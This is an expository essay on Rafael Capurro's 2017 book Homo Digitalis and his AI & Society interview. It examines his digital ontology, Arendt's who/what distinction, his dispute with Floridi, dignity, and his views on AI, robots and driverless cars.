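# Rafael Capurro's "Homo Digitalis" and "Digitization as an Ethical Challenge"

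## Capurro and the two works of 2017

Rafael Capurro, born in Uruguay in 1945, is a philosopher and information scientist who taught for more than twenty years in Stuttgart. In 2017 he published two works that present his mature view of digital technology: *Homo Digitalis*, a German collection of fourteen essays, and "Digitization as an ethical challenge", an interview in English in the journal *AI & Society*. "Homo digitalis" is Capurro's name for human beings as they now understand themselves through digital technology, not for a new species. He argues that digital technology is a way of understanding the world as well as a tool, and that people who live with it come to understand themselves in its terms. He sees the main ethical danger as mistaking a person for the data that describe them.

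Capurro came to these questions through documentation, the indexing and retrieval of scientific literature. The curriculum vitae on his website lists a philosophy degree from Buenos Aires (1971), a diploma in documentation from Frankfurt (1973), and a doctoral thesis on the concept of information from Düsseldorf (1978). He worked at documentation centres in Karlsruhe, and from 1986 to 2009 he was professor of information science and information ethics at what is now Stuttgart Media University. From 2000 to 2010 he sat on the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advised the European Commission, and was one of the rapporteurs for its opinions on electronic implants in the human body (2005) and synthetic biology (2009). He founded the *International Review of Information Ethics* and edited it from 2004 to 2018. His *Digital Library*, an index of his writings and projects,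 dates the archive of his International Center for Information Ethics from 1999 to 2018.

### The book

*Homo Digitalis* (Capurro, 2017) is 209 pages long and has three parts, each named after a branch of philosophy: ontology (four chapters), anthropology (five) and ethics (five).

Ontology is the study of what there is and what it means for something to be. In the first part, Capurro asks what things are when people interpret them from the standpoint of the digital. He calls this interpretation digital ontology. He begins with the Greeks. One chapter is about artificiality, another is about the return of the local, and a third disagrees with media critics who rely on Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners mistake shadows on a wall for reality.

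Anthropology here means philosophical anthropology, reflection on what human beings are or, as Capurro prefers to put it, who they are. His guiding question in the second part is who we are in the twenty-first century. The chapters deal with robots, with trust and anxiety in the information society, and with the "infosphere", a word the philosopher Luciano Floridi popularized for the whole environment of information in which people live.

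In philosophy, ethics is the study of how to live and act well, and in the third part Capurro asks what that requires in a digital society. One chapter compares traditions of direct and indirect speech in the Far East and in what he calls the "Far West". Another is about how the media have portrayed AIDS and how people with the disease present themselves. A third starts from the German philosopher Axel Honneth's theory of freedom. The last, "Digitale Ethik", is only about six pages long.

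*Homo Digitalis* is a mixture because all but one of its texts are revised versions of pieces Capurro had already published; the exception is a previously unpublished manuscript. His curriculum vitae lists a 1995 paper called "On Artificiality", and *Forschung und Praxis*, a list of his research, includes a 2009 essay on living in the message society. Both titles reappear as chapter titles in the book. If the chapters grew out of those papers, as seems likely, the book spans more than twenty years of his thinking.

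In *Rafael Capurro*, a review for the German journal *Communicatio Socialis*, the communication scholar Alexander Godulla (2018) compared the book to a collage in which Capurro constructs his subject anew each time from different periods and contexts. He found the selection in the third part somewhat arbitrary, which he blamed on the book's plan, but he thought the individual texts were tightly argued.

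Godulla also complained that the book is difficult. He wrote that overtaxing the reader with complexity is practically part of Capurro's linguistic programme, and that newcomers will find the part on ontology exhausting. The book itself contains some support for this. Chapter six is an email exchange between Capurro and the journalist Hans-Arthur Marsiske about the photograph of Barack Obama and his advisers watching the raid on Osama bin Laden, and in it Marsiske admits that he cannot follow all the ramifications of Capurro's thought. Godulla recommended starting with that chapter because its subject is at least concrete. As a bolder alternative, he suggested skipping the ontology and starting with part two.

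Still, Godulla liked the book. He praised Capurro's account of his own illness, which leads Capurro to ask what chances of a good life there are in a society of constant messages. He ended by comparing the book to the rabbit hole in *Alice in Wonderland*, which is more than worth visiting even if one doesn't solve every riddle. This is a fair verdict on a collection. But *Homo Digitalis* is a collage that never sets out Capurro's argument from start to finish, so readers have to piece it together themselves.

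### The interview

They will not find it in the interview either, although the interview is much easier to read. Hilmar Dunker and Ralf Bretting, the editors of the German business magazine *business impact*, interviewed Capurro and printed a short version in 2015. The text in *AI & Society* is an English translation of a longer version. The journal ran it in "Curmudgeon Corner", a column for short, opinionated pieces.

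Dunker and Bretting ask eleven questions, most of which one would expect from people who write for managers. They ask whether digital ethics exists and how it can help, why people post all day long, and whether networked machines are a Pandora's box. They also ask about robots, a new working class, what schools should teach, privacy, and whether Germany harms its own economy by worrying too much about data protection. The next question is about driverless cars, and the last is about companies that go global and lose touch with the places where they sell.

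A longer German text appears in *3TH1CS*, a collection that Philipp Otto and Eike Gräf edited for Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb). It differs a good deal from the English one, leaving out the questions about the working class, Germany's economy and global companies. The interviewers instead press Capurro with follow-ups, and at one point they tell him that he still has not answered whether robotics is dangerous. He replies that the technology is ambivalent, that the practical question is how much of their freedom and responsibility people want to hand to an algorithm, and that weighing this is far from trivial.

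That exchange is typical of the interview. Capurro tends to answer a question by asking who is meant by "we", or which culture the question comes from, and he covers a great deal of history in a paragraph. He often states a conclusion and points elsewhere for the reasons. Ten of the twenty-six works in the English version's list of references are his own. The interview is a set of answers, some of them very good, and it would be a mistake to judge it as a systematic treatise.

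### Subjects, objects and a shared world

Capurro sets out most of the philosophy behind his answers in his reply to the first question. He compares digitization with the beginning of the modern age in Europe, when people stopped seeing themselves chiefly as God's creatures and began to see themselves as autonomous beings, who set their own rules. This change brought a picture of the human being as a subject, a mind that thinks and knows, separate from the objects in what Capurro pointedly calls the "so-called outside world".

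René Descartes gave the picture its classic form in the seventeenth century. He resolved to doubt whatever he could, and found that he could not doubt that he was thinking. The mind was therefore certain of itself first, and had to infer the existence of tables, other people and even its own body. This starting point raises the problem of how a mind can be sure that anything exists outside it. It also has an advantage, because one can measure a world of objects separate from the mind. Capurro adds, in the German text in the bpb volume, that the modern subject made everything, including itself, into an object of quantifiable research.

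Capurro thinks that modern science and technology owe their success to this division between subject and object. He notes the irony that the same science kept pushing human beings out of the centre: Copernicus moved the earth, Darwin placed us among the animals, and Freud denied that we are masters of our own consciousness. Capurro also traces the exploitation of nature and Europe's domination of other peoples to the division, which attributes a great deal to a theory of knowledge. Spain had conquered Mexico and Peru about a century before Descartes published anything, and Capurro offers no argument that the conquerors needed the division. But he needs only the claim that modern Europeans learned to picture themselves as subjects separate from a world of objects, which is much easier to accept.

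The alternative comes from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who in *Being and Time* (1927) described human existence as "being-in-the-world", hyphenated because he meant a single thing. We exist from the start among things we use and people we deal with, and we can't be separated from the world the way water can be poured out of a glass. Philosophers arrive at Descartes's isolated mind later, by leaving most of this out.

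Heidegger's own example is a hammer. A carpenter at work simply uses it, without first perceiving an object with a certain weight and colour and then assigning it a use. The hammer makes sense because of the nails, the nails because of the boards, and the boards because somebody wants a house to live in. If the hammer breaks, the carpenter may stop and inspect it as a mere thing with properties, but that way of looking comes second. A note to agora42's *Zwischen Himmel und Hölle* (2017), a long interview with Capurro in a German magazine of philosophy and economics, explains "world" in this sense as a web of meanings and references that human understanding forms, above all through language. We share this web with others, and practical dealings with things come before theories about them. The note adds that Ludwig Wittgenstein and, in some respects, the American pragmatists held much the same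 view.

In the *AI & Society* interview, Capurro adapts the phrase, writing that to be human now means "being-in-the-networked-world, most but not all of the time". The things we live among are increasingly connected to one another and to us, and a connected thing is no longer the self-contained object that faced the modern subject. The words "most but not all of the time" leave room for life offline.

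One consequence is that there is no separate digital world. Being digital is one way of being in the world that everybody shares, so a person who spends the evening on a social network has not left that world. In the bpb text, Capurro suggests that people who experience the digital as a second world, cut off from physical life, can become ill from it in a way that resembles addiction. He told agora42 that in the 1990s he and others really believed in two worlds, one virtual and one material, and that he even compared software to the angels of medieval philosophy, which were intelligences without bodies. He now points out that the computer and its bits were always matter and energy, and that people ignored this in the excitement.

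Heidegger is difficult to combine with a story about technological change. If he is right, human beings were never minds shut up inside themselves, in 1641 or today, so digitization cannot have turned isolated subjects into connected ones. Capurro's wording mostly allows for this. He says that digitization changes our self-understanding, meaning that the old picture becomes harder to believe for people who are visibly entangled with things and with each other all day. Read this way, the claim is consistent. But it is a claim about what people believe, so it can be tested against evidence, and the interview contains very little. Capurro also asks whose self-understanding "our" refers to, but does not really answer.

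### What Capurro means by digital ethics

Capurro defines digital ethics as critical reflection about ourselves in a world shaped by digital technology. In the German text, this reflection is about the good life in such a world, which shows that he has more in mind than rules for programmers.

Capurro traces digital ethics to the 1940s, before it had that name, and cites the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum as pioneers. It was first called computer ethics and dealt mainly with the professional duties of computer scientists, although both men knew that it concerned the whole of society. The wider view became more common in the 1980s with talk of an "information society", and UNESCO held its first congress on the subject in 1997. Capurro has used the term "digital ethics" since 2009, when the Academy of Korean Studies invited him to speak on it in Seoul.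 His former university opened an Institute for Digital Ethics in 2014. The term has lasted, and Grimm, Trost and Zöllner have since used it as the title of a German handbook, *Digitale Ethik*, whose many contributors include Capurro.

Capurro treats digital ethics as one part of information ethics, which also covers questions about information and communication that do not depend on computers. His chapter on direct and indirect speech is an example, since when to speak plainly and when to hint was a moral question long before computers existed.

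Capurro also uses the word "ethics" more narrowly than most people do. For him, morality is custom, the *mores* by which people in fact live, and ethics is the philosophical discipline that examines it. He takes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault the formula that ethics is the "problematization" of morality, which means questioning what people had simply been doing. In the bpb text he warns that whoever uses one word for both will confuse reflection on morality with morality itself, as happens with economics and the economy. The distinction lets him give a two-part answer to the editors' opening question. Digitization is certainly changing our customs, as changes in the conditions of life always have. Whether the new customs are good is a separate question, which belongs to ethics.

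Ethics therefore cannot help people decide in quite the way Dunker and Bretting hope. Ethicists can expose a prejudice or show that a seemingly clear concept is unclear. They can set out the options and their likely effects, and explain how the matter looks from another language or culture. They cannot make the decision for anyone or take over the responsibility for it. Capurro compares them with medical researchers. Sick people are glad that somebody has done the research and can advise them to live differently. People who no longer know how to cope with a digitized life need ethical research of similar quality, which nobody can produce at the push of a button.

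Capurro does not always keep to this modest role. In the same interview he calls for global rules of fair play on the internet and for institutions to enforce them, and he condemns as inhuman the demand that everyone communicate everything to everybody. These are moral judgements, and questioning customs is not enough to reach them. He also needs some view of what a person is and what we owe to one another.

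## What digital technology does to our understanding of ourselves

Capurro's view of what a person is starts from a more general claim about how people decide what anything is. *Homo Digitalis* opens with this claim, a digital ontology, and returns to its "sense and limits" in chapter four. The argument has four steps, which Capurro (2006) works out at length in *Towards an Ontological Foundation of Information Ethics*.

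### Digital ontology in four steps

Capurro's argument starts from Heidegger's idea that what counts as a thing depends on an interpretation of being. In Heidegger's example, a carpenter finds a hammer too heavy for the job. A physicist who weighs the same hammer finds a mass, and no mass is too heavy in itself. The hammer's place on the bench becomes a position in space like any other. Modern scientists treated all of nature this way. They decided in advance to look for what they could measure, such as motion and force, and only then could anything count as a fact of physics.

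Capurro claims that the digital is now such an interpretation. Its roots are Greek. Aristotle thought that mathematicians separate points and numbers from natural things: a point has a position but no place, and a number has neither. Computers put these detached points and numbers into an electromagnetic medium. The eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley held that, for the objects of knowledge, to be is to be perceived. Capurro's version for the present is "to be is to be digital". He means that people now believe they understand a thing insofar as they can digitize it, not that the world consists of bits. *Ethical Issues of Online Communication Research* uses the word "digitability" for what people look for in things when they think this way.

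The third step is that the digital is one possible interpretation among others. Suppose a woman wakes up feeling rested, sees that her watch has scored her night 54 out of 100, and concludes that she slept badly. She has let the digital record determine what kind of night she had. She could instead trust how she feels, or ask her husband whether she was restless.

Finally, Capurro (2020) warns in *The Age of Artificial Intelligences* that the digital perspective can become a metaphysical world view, or politically an ideology, if people hold it dogmatically and shield it from criticism. He uses "metaphysics" for any fixed answer to the question of what things really are, and "ontology" for asking the question and leaving it open. In the 2006 paper he adds, again following Heidegger, that metaphysicians have equated being with presence and forgotten the past and the future. The sleep score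 is present in this sense because it is the same at noon as it was at dawn, and it includes nothing about what kept her up at three or what she is dreading tomorrow.

One can accept the first and third steps without accepting much else in Heidegger. A forester and a painter find different things in the same wood, and neither is wrong. The second step is a claim about what people today believe, and Capurro's evidence for it is as thin here as in the interview. He calls it a conjecture and grants that most people don't live by it explicitly. He cites the sociologist Manuel Castells's books on the information age and a handbook of the philosophy of computing as signs that it is true. But a handbook on that subject would treat computing as important whatever people in general believed. It is much easier to believe that many people in many settings treat the digital record as the final authority,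 and this weaker claim is enough for what Capurro goes on to argue about persons.

### The dispute with Floridi

Luciano Floridi's theory of the infosphere is easy to confuse with digital ontology. Brey (2008), in *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?*, summarizes its central claims as being that everything that exists can be described as an information object, and that all such objects have intrinsic value and deserve moral respect. Floridi draws four norms from this. People ought to avoid causing "entropy" in the infosphere, prevent it, remove it, and extend and enrich the infosphere. Capurro (2017), in *Library and information science in an age of messages*, remarks that Floridi's philosophy is close to his own early research on the Greek and Latin roots of the word "information". He says he later moved away from that work, "becoming less metaphysical and more existential".

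In 2006 Capurro objected that Floridi and his co-author Jeff Sanders were wrong to ask what is good for an information entity and for the infosphere in general. He asks what is good for people who have bodies and live with others. A description of a body as data is not the body itself. And if we owe protection to a patient's file, we owe it because of the patient, since the file has no dignity of its own.

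Capurro (2008), in *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology*, argues that value arises when people use, exchange and compare things, and is not a property of the things themselves. A diamond in itself is therefore worth nothing. He also thinks that Floridi's norms are impossible to follow. On his reading, they make it wrong to delete spam, because doing so destroys information. He cites an estimate that people sent nearly 97 billion emails a day in 2007, of which over 40 billion were spam.

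Floridi (2008) replied to Capurro and several other critics in *Information Ethics*, and Capurro reprinted the reply on his website with a rejoinder after nearly every paragraph. The exchange was bad-tempered, with Capurro advising Floridi to read Kant again and each man explaining elementary points to the other.

Floridi's corrections were nevertheless good. He wrote that the infosphere is everything there is, considered as structures, and not a second reality beside the physical one. Structures are relations, and a relation such as "being taller than" is neither analogue nor digital, so the infosphere is not digital. By "entropy" he means the destruction or impoverishment of being, not the quantity that physicists and engineers measure. He also told Brey that an information object has only minimal value, which other considerations can override, and that destroying one may even be a duty,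 which answers the objection about spam.

Capurro admitted that he had misread the infosphere as digital. The mistake is understandable, because Floridi himself writes in *The Future Development of the Information Society* that digital technologies are "re-ontologizing the very nature of" the infosphere, and something they remake so thoroughly is easily assumed to be digital itself. But Capurro still objected that Floridi's theory is metaphysics in the bad sense, a new Platonism with structures in place of Plato's forms.

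The charge is only half right. Floridi does call his position metaphysical and welcomes the association with Plato. But he also holds that every description adopts a "level of abstraction" chosen for a purpose. One can describe a building as an architect would or as a lawyer would, and which description is right depends on what it is for. He says that people are informational organisms but "not just" that. This is very close to Capurro's own third step, and a dogmatist would not say it. The charge better fits a later paper that Capurro quotes, in which Floridi writes that "the ultimate nature of reality is structural". The word "ultimate" leaves little room for other interpretations. Their deeper disagreement is about value. Floridi thinks that everything has a little value simply by existing, while Capurro thinks that there is no value without somebody who values things.

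### One networked world

Digital ontology also changes how people picture themselves. The modern subject looked out at a world of separate objects. A driver using a navigation app, by contrast, sees a traffic jam on the map because other drivers' phones send their speed, and her own phone sends hers, which changes the map for the drivers behind her. She can hardly think of herself as a spectator of an outside world when her own movements are part of what she sees.

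People were not isolated before the internet. Capurro argues that they could design a digital network because they already lived among things that refer to one another, as a hammer refers to nails.

For the same reason, Capurro treats the difference between online and offline as a matter of how people choose to live and how well they can protect their privacy, not as a border between two worlds. In his 2008 paper, he called the idea of a separate digital sphere a delusion that repeats Descartes's split between mind and matter. A practical reason to agree with him is that harm to a person's data can also affect their life offline. For example, a false entry in a credit file can stop somebody from renting a flat.

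Capurro is more worried about living online all the time. He suspects that much of the enthusiasm for the "Internet of Things", the project of connecting everyday objects to the network, comes from the industry's desire for data. Engineers could build many intelligent devices to work on their own, but then companies would not get the data they want. He fears that connecting everything would eventually turn things and people alike into a "bunch of digital data", and that a "who" might be confused with a "what".

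### Who and what

Homo digitalis is the result of applying digital ontology to ourselves. Capurro (2019), in *Enculturating Algorithms*, calls it the present "casting" of ourselves, his word for an interpretation that shapes how a world appears. This casting allows people to turn themselves into things made of data, which he calls reification. He uses the distinction between who and what somebody is to explain what is lost when they do.

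The distinction between what and who somebody is comes from *The Human Condition* (1958) by the political philosopher Hannah Arendt. What somebody is consists of their qualities, talents and shortcomings. Who they are becomes apparent when they act and speak among other people. Two nurses may have the same age, training and record, but a patient both have cared for will not confuse them. Arendt adds that we cannot produce our "who" at will, and that others usually see it better than we do. She compares it to the daimon of Greek religion, a spirit that looks over a man's shoulder all his life and is visible only to the people he meets.

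Capurro's other source is the Australian philosopher Michael Eldred, with whom he and the lawyer Daniel Nagel wrote *Digital Whoness* (2013). Eldred thinks of identity in terms of masks. We find ways of being somebody in the world, such as teacher or eldest son, and take some of them on. The central mask is our own name. Capurro connects this with the Latin *persona*, the mask or role of an actor. He concludes that a "who" "happens as an encounter", as people acknowledge or refuse to acknowledge one another within a shared culture. He says it is nothing permanent or substantial, neither an immortal soul nor Descartes's thinking thing.

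This is why Capurro turns to the theatre, and to *Hamlet* in particular. The play opens with a guard asking "Who's there?" Soon a ghost appears in the figure of the dead king. Hamlet's friend Horatio orders it to speak, but it leaves without answering. The guards can say exactly what the ghost looks like, but this doesn't tell them who it is. At the end of the play, soldiers carry off the dead Hamlet "like a soldier", which is one more mask, and one that doesn't obviously fit him, since he hesitates for most of the play. Capurro thinks the play brings out the masking and unmasking in all human life, and that it is a mistake to take one mask for the only true self.

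In 2019, Capurro defines the ethical difference as the difference between who and what we are, and he wants an ethics of algorithms to take it into account. His earlier papers use the term differently. In 2006 it meant taking care of our bodily existence, and in 2008 it meant the difference between pricing things and esteeming people. It is best to go by the 2019 definition.

Reification is not always bad. A curriculum vitae reifies its author, and employers need it. Capurro calls digital reification "deeply ambiguous" because a profile can promote or destroy a person. It becomes a problem when people treat a profile as the truth about who someone is. He adds that profiles "shine back" on the people they describe and can change how those people understand themselves.

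### A profile that matches the wrong person

Capurro gives the example of algorithms that search for potential criminals before they have committed a crime. He warns that nobody can guarantee that the persona in the data "matches me and not someone else", but he doesn't develop the example.

Suppose a police force uses such a program, and a nurse called Anna buys a second-hand phone whose previous owner was in touch with a gang of burglars. The program links the phone's old contacts to Anna's name and gives her a high risk score. Officers search her flat, and her employer hears about it.

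The ordinary idea of error explains nearly everything that has gone wrong here. The police have the wrong person, and they should correct the record, apologize and compensate her. We can see this without a theory of whoness. Capurro's wording also conflates the question of which person a profile describes with the question of who that person is in Arendt's sense. When we ask whose profile this is, we are asking the first question, and a receipt for the phone or a fingerprint can answer it. These are facts about what somebody is or has, not about who they are in Arendt's sense.

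The distinction becomes more useful if we remove the error. Suppose the phone was always Anna's, and she rings those numbers because her brother has bad friends. Every entry in the profile is now true, so there is nothing to correct, but the program still gives her a high score and the officers still search her flat. On Capurro's account, the officers have treated some facts about her past as the truth about who she is, although she has done nothing and nobody has asked her to explain herself. More data would only give them a longer list of facts. Because of the score, Anna might also stop ringing her brother and begin to see herself as a suspect.

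The law already addresses Capurro's concern through principles such as the presumption of innocence and the right to a hearing, and statisticians recognize that a group's crime rate is weak evidence about any one member. These rules are more useful to a police officer than Capurro's distinction. Detectives have to work with facts about what people are and have done, and he offers no test for when such facts are good enough to act on. But he does offer a reason why the rules matter even when the technology works well. An objection based only on the mistakes of crime prediction would lose its force as the programs improved.

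### People who cannot take part

If a "who" arises when people acknowledge one another, then newborn babies and patients in a coma, who cannot acknowledge anyone, might be only a "what", which would be alarming.

Floridi put a version of this problem to Capurro in 2008, when he asked whether Capurro would have no value if nobody valued him. Capurro answered that he could not imagine being alone in the world with nobody to value him, and he called the argument solipsistic and sophistic. This is a poor answer, because the question does not require anyone to be alone. Floridi points out elsewhere in his replies that many people in history failed to assign intrinsic value to slaves, women, Jews and many others, who were not alone in the world.

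Capurro has a better answer for them than the one he gave. He says that we show who we are by refusing to acknowledge others as well as by acknowledging them. A slave owner who gives orders, fears a revolt and punishes insolence is dealing with a person, whatever he claims to believe. His refusal to acknowledge the slave is part of their relationship, so it also shows who he is.

This doesn't help the patient in a coma, who neither gives nor takes orders. Arendt says that a "who" can stay hidden only in complete silence and perfect passivity, which is close to the patient's condition. She could add that the hidden "who" still exists. Capurro can't easily say this, because he has denied that a "who" is anything permanent.

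In his 2006 paper, Capurro explains dignity through bodily existence, the finite life each of us leads between birth and death, and says that we are morally required to respect it. He takes from Heidegger two ways of caring for another person. We can "leap in" and do what the other would otherwise have to do, or "leap ahead" and help them take care of it themselves. A nurse who turns and washes an unconscious patient leaps in, and the patient does not have to give anything back.

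This answer is humane, but it changes the theory. Mutual recognition now explains how a "who" appears to others, while bodily life and its need for care explain why somebody matters. Capurro never makes this distinction explicit. He also says the human body is special because it is open to a world, and it isn't clear how much of that openness a patient with severe brain damage retains. Still, the two papers are stronger together than the 2019 paper is alone.

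### Kant without a second world

The other difficulty is that Capurro seems to contradict himself about Immanuel Kant. In the 2017 interview, he says that viewing people as data for economic purposes isn't wrong in itself, provided that nobody considers them a mere bunch of data, and he calls this a Kantian argument. Two years later, he says that whoness is "not noumenal Kantian personhood".

Kant held that persons have dignity, whereas things have a price. We may therefore treat a person partly as a means, as we do a taxi driver, but never merely as a means. Capurro's sentence about data has the same form, and the important word in it is "mere". But Kant also had a theory of why persons have dignity. He thought that they belong to the world of appearances as creatures with bodies and senses, but that as free beings they also belong to a "noumenal" world beyond anything we can experience,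 which is the source of their dignity.

Capurro accepts Kant's rule against putting a price on people but rejects his explanation for it. He says so fairly clearly in the 2008 paper, where he keeps Kant's distinction between value and dignity but traces dignity to the "immanent interplay" in which people evaluate things and esteem one another. He argues that only beings who evaluate can give a thing a value, and that such a being cannot become an object with a value without losing its status as the one who evaluates. A person can therefore follow Kant's rule without believing in a noumenal world.

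Capurro's replacement is weaker than Kant's original explanation. Someone who sets prices is not necessarily beyond price, and Floridi objected that animals evaluate too, when they choose food or a mate. Capurro answered that only people can become aware of themselves as the source of value, but this again leaves out babies and patients in a coma. Kant's explanation also has trouble with them, because it ties dignity to freedom and reason, but it never makes a person's dignity depend on what other people think of them. If Capurro wants a dignity that nobody can take away, he cannot base it on people's esteem for one another, and has to base it on bodily existence here too.

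## Whether machines can be intelligent, autonomous or responsible

The body is also central to Capurro's account of artificial intelligence, because he thinks human intelligence belongs to somebody who has a body and shares a world with others. He follows Hubert Dreyfus, the American philosopher who used Heidegger's philosophy to criticize the AI research of his day in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Programmers were then trying to turn experts' knowledge into explicit rules. Dreyfus replied that much of what people know is skill. A waiter who carries a full tray through a crowded room does not apply rules about where to put his elbows, and he could never write all such rules down. Capurro recalls making a similar argument to a congress of German philosophers in 1987.

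Part of this argument is out of date, because engineers no longer write explicit rules for most AI systems. These systems learn patterns from examples, including patterns that nobody could state. In *Toward a Comparative Theory of Agents*, Capurro (2012) accepted that building intelligence from the bottom up might produce useful results. But he thought that what an agent is made of affects which beliefs, needs and desires it can have. A robot usually moves because it has a battery and a program. It does not get hungry, and it has no life that could go well or badly.

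### Artificial roses

Capurro (2019), in *Ethical Issues of Humanoid-Human Interaction*, takes his idea of the artificial from the Italian sociologist Massimo Negrotti. Negrotti holds that the maker of an artificial thing chooses a natural model, looks at it from a certain point of view, and copies what seems essential from there. A silk rose, for example, copies the look of a rose but leaves out the scent and the roots. Unlike a real rose, it also never wilts. Negrotti thinks that copies always lose some properties and gain others in this way, and that they strengthen, weaken or change features of the original.

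Capurro applies this to computers. In his 2020 paper, he writes that what matters about artificial intelligence is the difference that comes from working in another medium, and not the "asymptotic and unachievable approach to human intelligence". (An asymptote is a line that a curve comes ever closer to without reaching.)

Capurro may mean by "unachievable" that a computer will never have human intelligence, together with the body and the life that go with it. If so, he is right, just as a silk rose will never be a rose. If he means instead that computers cannot match people at intellectual work, his prediction has turned out badly, because AI systems now prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. The first reading is fairer to him, because he says in the same paper that other machines and living beings already surpass us in many respects, and that the main question is how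 we might live with or without artificial intelligences.

In a 1986 talk, reprinted in his collection *Quaestiones Disputatae*, Capurro described AI as a staging of thought, a show in which machines give the impression of thinking. But he left open whether they would one day really think. He saw no difficulty in principle in reproducing some human characteristics artificially, whether by biological means or in other substances.

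Capurro uses the plural "artificial intelligences" in the title of the 2020 paper to make the subject less mysterious. He found it in an article by the Finnish security researcher Kimmo Halunen, and hopes it will direct attention to particular applications and how they differ from one another and from us. Halunen's example is a Google image classifier that researchers tricked into mistaking a turtle for a rifle, an error no small child would make. The plural suited a time when one program recognized faces and another filtered spam. It fits less well now that a single language model can translate a contract, write software and discuss Kant, although we can still ask which model a hospital uses and what for.

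### A grin without a cat

Capurro, who had been a Jesuit for eight years, often compares artificial intelligence with angels. In 1988, he heard the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argue that, since people have to learn language from others, one or more intelligences must have created it without learning it. Capurro took this for a proof of God's existence, but when they discussed it afterwards, she asked him, "Why God? Haven't you ever heard about angels?"

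The theologian Karl Rahner showed Capurro that we can learn from comparing ourselves with the angels of medieval philosophy, which philosophers called "separate intelligences". God's knowledge is too unlike ours for a useful comparison, but angels, like us, are creatures who know things. According to Thomas Aquinas, people form general ideas from what they have seen and heard and must return to the senses to use them, while angels need no senses. The comparison shows what is peculiar to human knowledge, whether or not angels exist.

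In a 1993 essay, also in the collection, Capurro gives artificial intelligence the same role. He calls the comparison "witty" in Kant's sense, meaning that wit finds similarities between unlike things and judgement then has to check them. He told agora42 that by the nineteenth century Europeans could still define themselves by comparison with the animals they had evolved from, but no longer with anything above them. In his account, an intelligence of our own making, more powerful than ours in some respects though not divine, filled that gap.

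Capurro joked to agora42 that a grin without a cat is like thinking without a body, alluding to the Cheshire Cat in *Alice in Wonderland*, which vanishes and leaves its grin behind. He was criticizing strong AI, the philosophical view that a mind is a program and that a computer running the right program would really think.

Capurro's argument that intelligence needs a body is not enough to refute strong AI. Defenders of strong AI agree that a mind needs a body, but they think the body can be made of silicon. Capurro would have to show that it must be made of flesh. He gives reasons for thinking that a machine without needs would have a very different kind of intelligence from ours, but these don't show that it would have none.

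The comparison works better against Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. Moravec, a roboticist, imagined in 1988 that surgeons might one day transfer a person's mind into a machine. Kurzweil, an inventor, predicted in 1999 that machines would overtake human intelligence and people would merge with them. Capurro calls such ideas "cybergnosis", after the Gnostics of late antiquity, who taught that the spirit is trapped in matter and can escape through knowledge. He also quotes Pascal's remark that whoever wants to act the angel acts the beast, and points out that the French verb *faire* can mean "make" as well as "act".

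Moravec's hope of leaving the body behind does resemble a religious one, and Capurro is right to ask what would remain of a person who did so. But the prediction that machines will surpass us does not depend on this hope, because a machine could outdo every human scientist without any human mind having left its body. Resembling an old religious belief also does not make a belief false. Capurro explains why superintelligence appeals to people who no longer believe in angels, but he does not show that it will not arrive.

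### Robots in Japan and the West

Capurro suspects that the fear of robots is partly Western too. When Dunker and Bretting asked him in the 2017 interview what the greatest dangers of robotization were, he said the question might show a Western bias. In Buddhist and Shinto cultures, he said, people connect robots with play and theatre, and do not think of the self as something fixed that a machine could threaten. Europeans have their own tradition of marionettes and mechanical musicians, but they tend to see robots as a danger to human dignity. Capurro saw this fear as a symptom of their belief that humans are at the centre of things, a belief that digitization calls into question.

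In the chapter on humanoid robots, Capurro cites Naho Kitano, who explains that *rinri*, the Japanese word for ethics, means the study of how to achieve harmony in a community, whereas Western ethics starts from the individual. Kitano adds that responsibility in Japan was traditionally inseparable from a person's role in the community. Makoto Nakada, whom Capurro quotes in 2020, thinks the real ethical challenge in Japan is how robots become part of the "interplay between Japanese minds", which he connects with Buddhist selflessness.

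These are claims about ideas, and Capurro offers no surveys to show that ordinary people in Japan and Germany feel differently about robots, or that religion explains any difference. He quotes Cosima Wagner's book *Robotica Nipponica*, which suggests other causes. Wagner connects Japan's "social" robots with the expectations of the state and industry and with an ageing population. She also mentions that the Japanese reject military uses of robots, so they are not simply more relaxed about the technology. Capurro himself warns that cultures are not closed entities.

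Nakada's remark raises a harder problem for Capurro. If a "who" is not permanent and comes about as people acknowledge one another, it is not obvious why a robot that a family talks to every day could not become one. Capurro replies that artificial intelligences may mimic a self, but are "(so far) not a who but a what". He needs a reason besides acknowledgement to support this, and one is that a robot has no life of its own to care for.

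### The driverless car

"Enculturating Algorithms" quotes a December 1926 report in the *Milwaukee Sentinel* announcing that a "phantom" car would tour the city with nobody at the wheel. A second car behind it sent the commands by radio, so the person responsible was only a few metres away. In the interview, Capurro argues that the word "autonomous" overstates how much today's driverless cars have changed this.

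Capurro uses "autonomy" in the sense it has in moral philosophy, where autonomous agents set their own norms and take responsibility for what they do. Engineers can program traffic rules into a self-driving car, but the car cannot reflect on the rules or interpret them, and the only reasons it can give for a decision are those its makers put in. It is therefore heteronomous, meaning it acts on norms set by others. If something goes wrong, the manufacturers, programmers and buyers have to deal with it.

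Suppose a fallen tree blocks the lane, and the only way past is over a solid white line. A human driver considers what the line is for, sees that the road ahead is clear, and crosses it. A car that only follows the rule stops and waits. Its engineers can add an exception for fallen trees, but then they have interpreted the rule for the car, and the exception may not cover the next obstacle.

Capurro allows that such a car is autonomous in the engineers' sense. In the 2012 paper, he explains that engineers call a robot autonomous if it can do what its programmers want, including learning what they want it to learn, without a direct connection to them. On this definition, an autonomous car is one that no longer needs the second car behind it. People make a mistake when they take the engineers' word in the philosophers' sense and conclude that the car is to blame for a crash.

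The inference from heteronomy to a lack of responsibility is a little too quick, because people who act on norms set by others are often responsible for what they do. A soldier who obeys an order to shoot prisoners, for example, is responsible because he could have questioned the order, which the car could not do. Responsibility therefore depends on whether an agent is capable of autonomy, and the conclusion about the car holds only if the car lacks this ability.

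Capurro acknowledges this with a proviso that was a joke in 2017. His conclusion holds "at least as long as" cars and other such things "do not mutate into philosophers" with whom one could continue the conversation.

Capurro also thinks the debate about driverless cars starts in the wrong place, and that people should first ask what kind of mobility they want. He sees these cars as a symptom that something is wrong with transport, from the traffic in New Delhi and São Paulo to the effect on the climate. In 2019 he adds that a society could avoid many of the dilemmas philosophers worry about by reserving whole road systems for automated vehicles, though it would have to decide who gains and who loses. These are better questions than whom a car should run over if it has to choose, and a city council can answer them.

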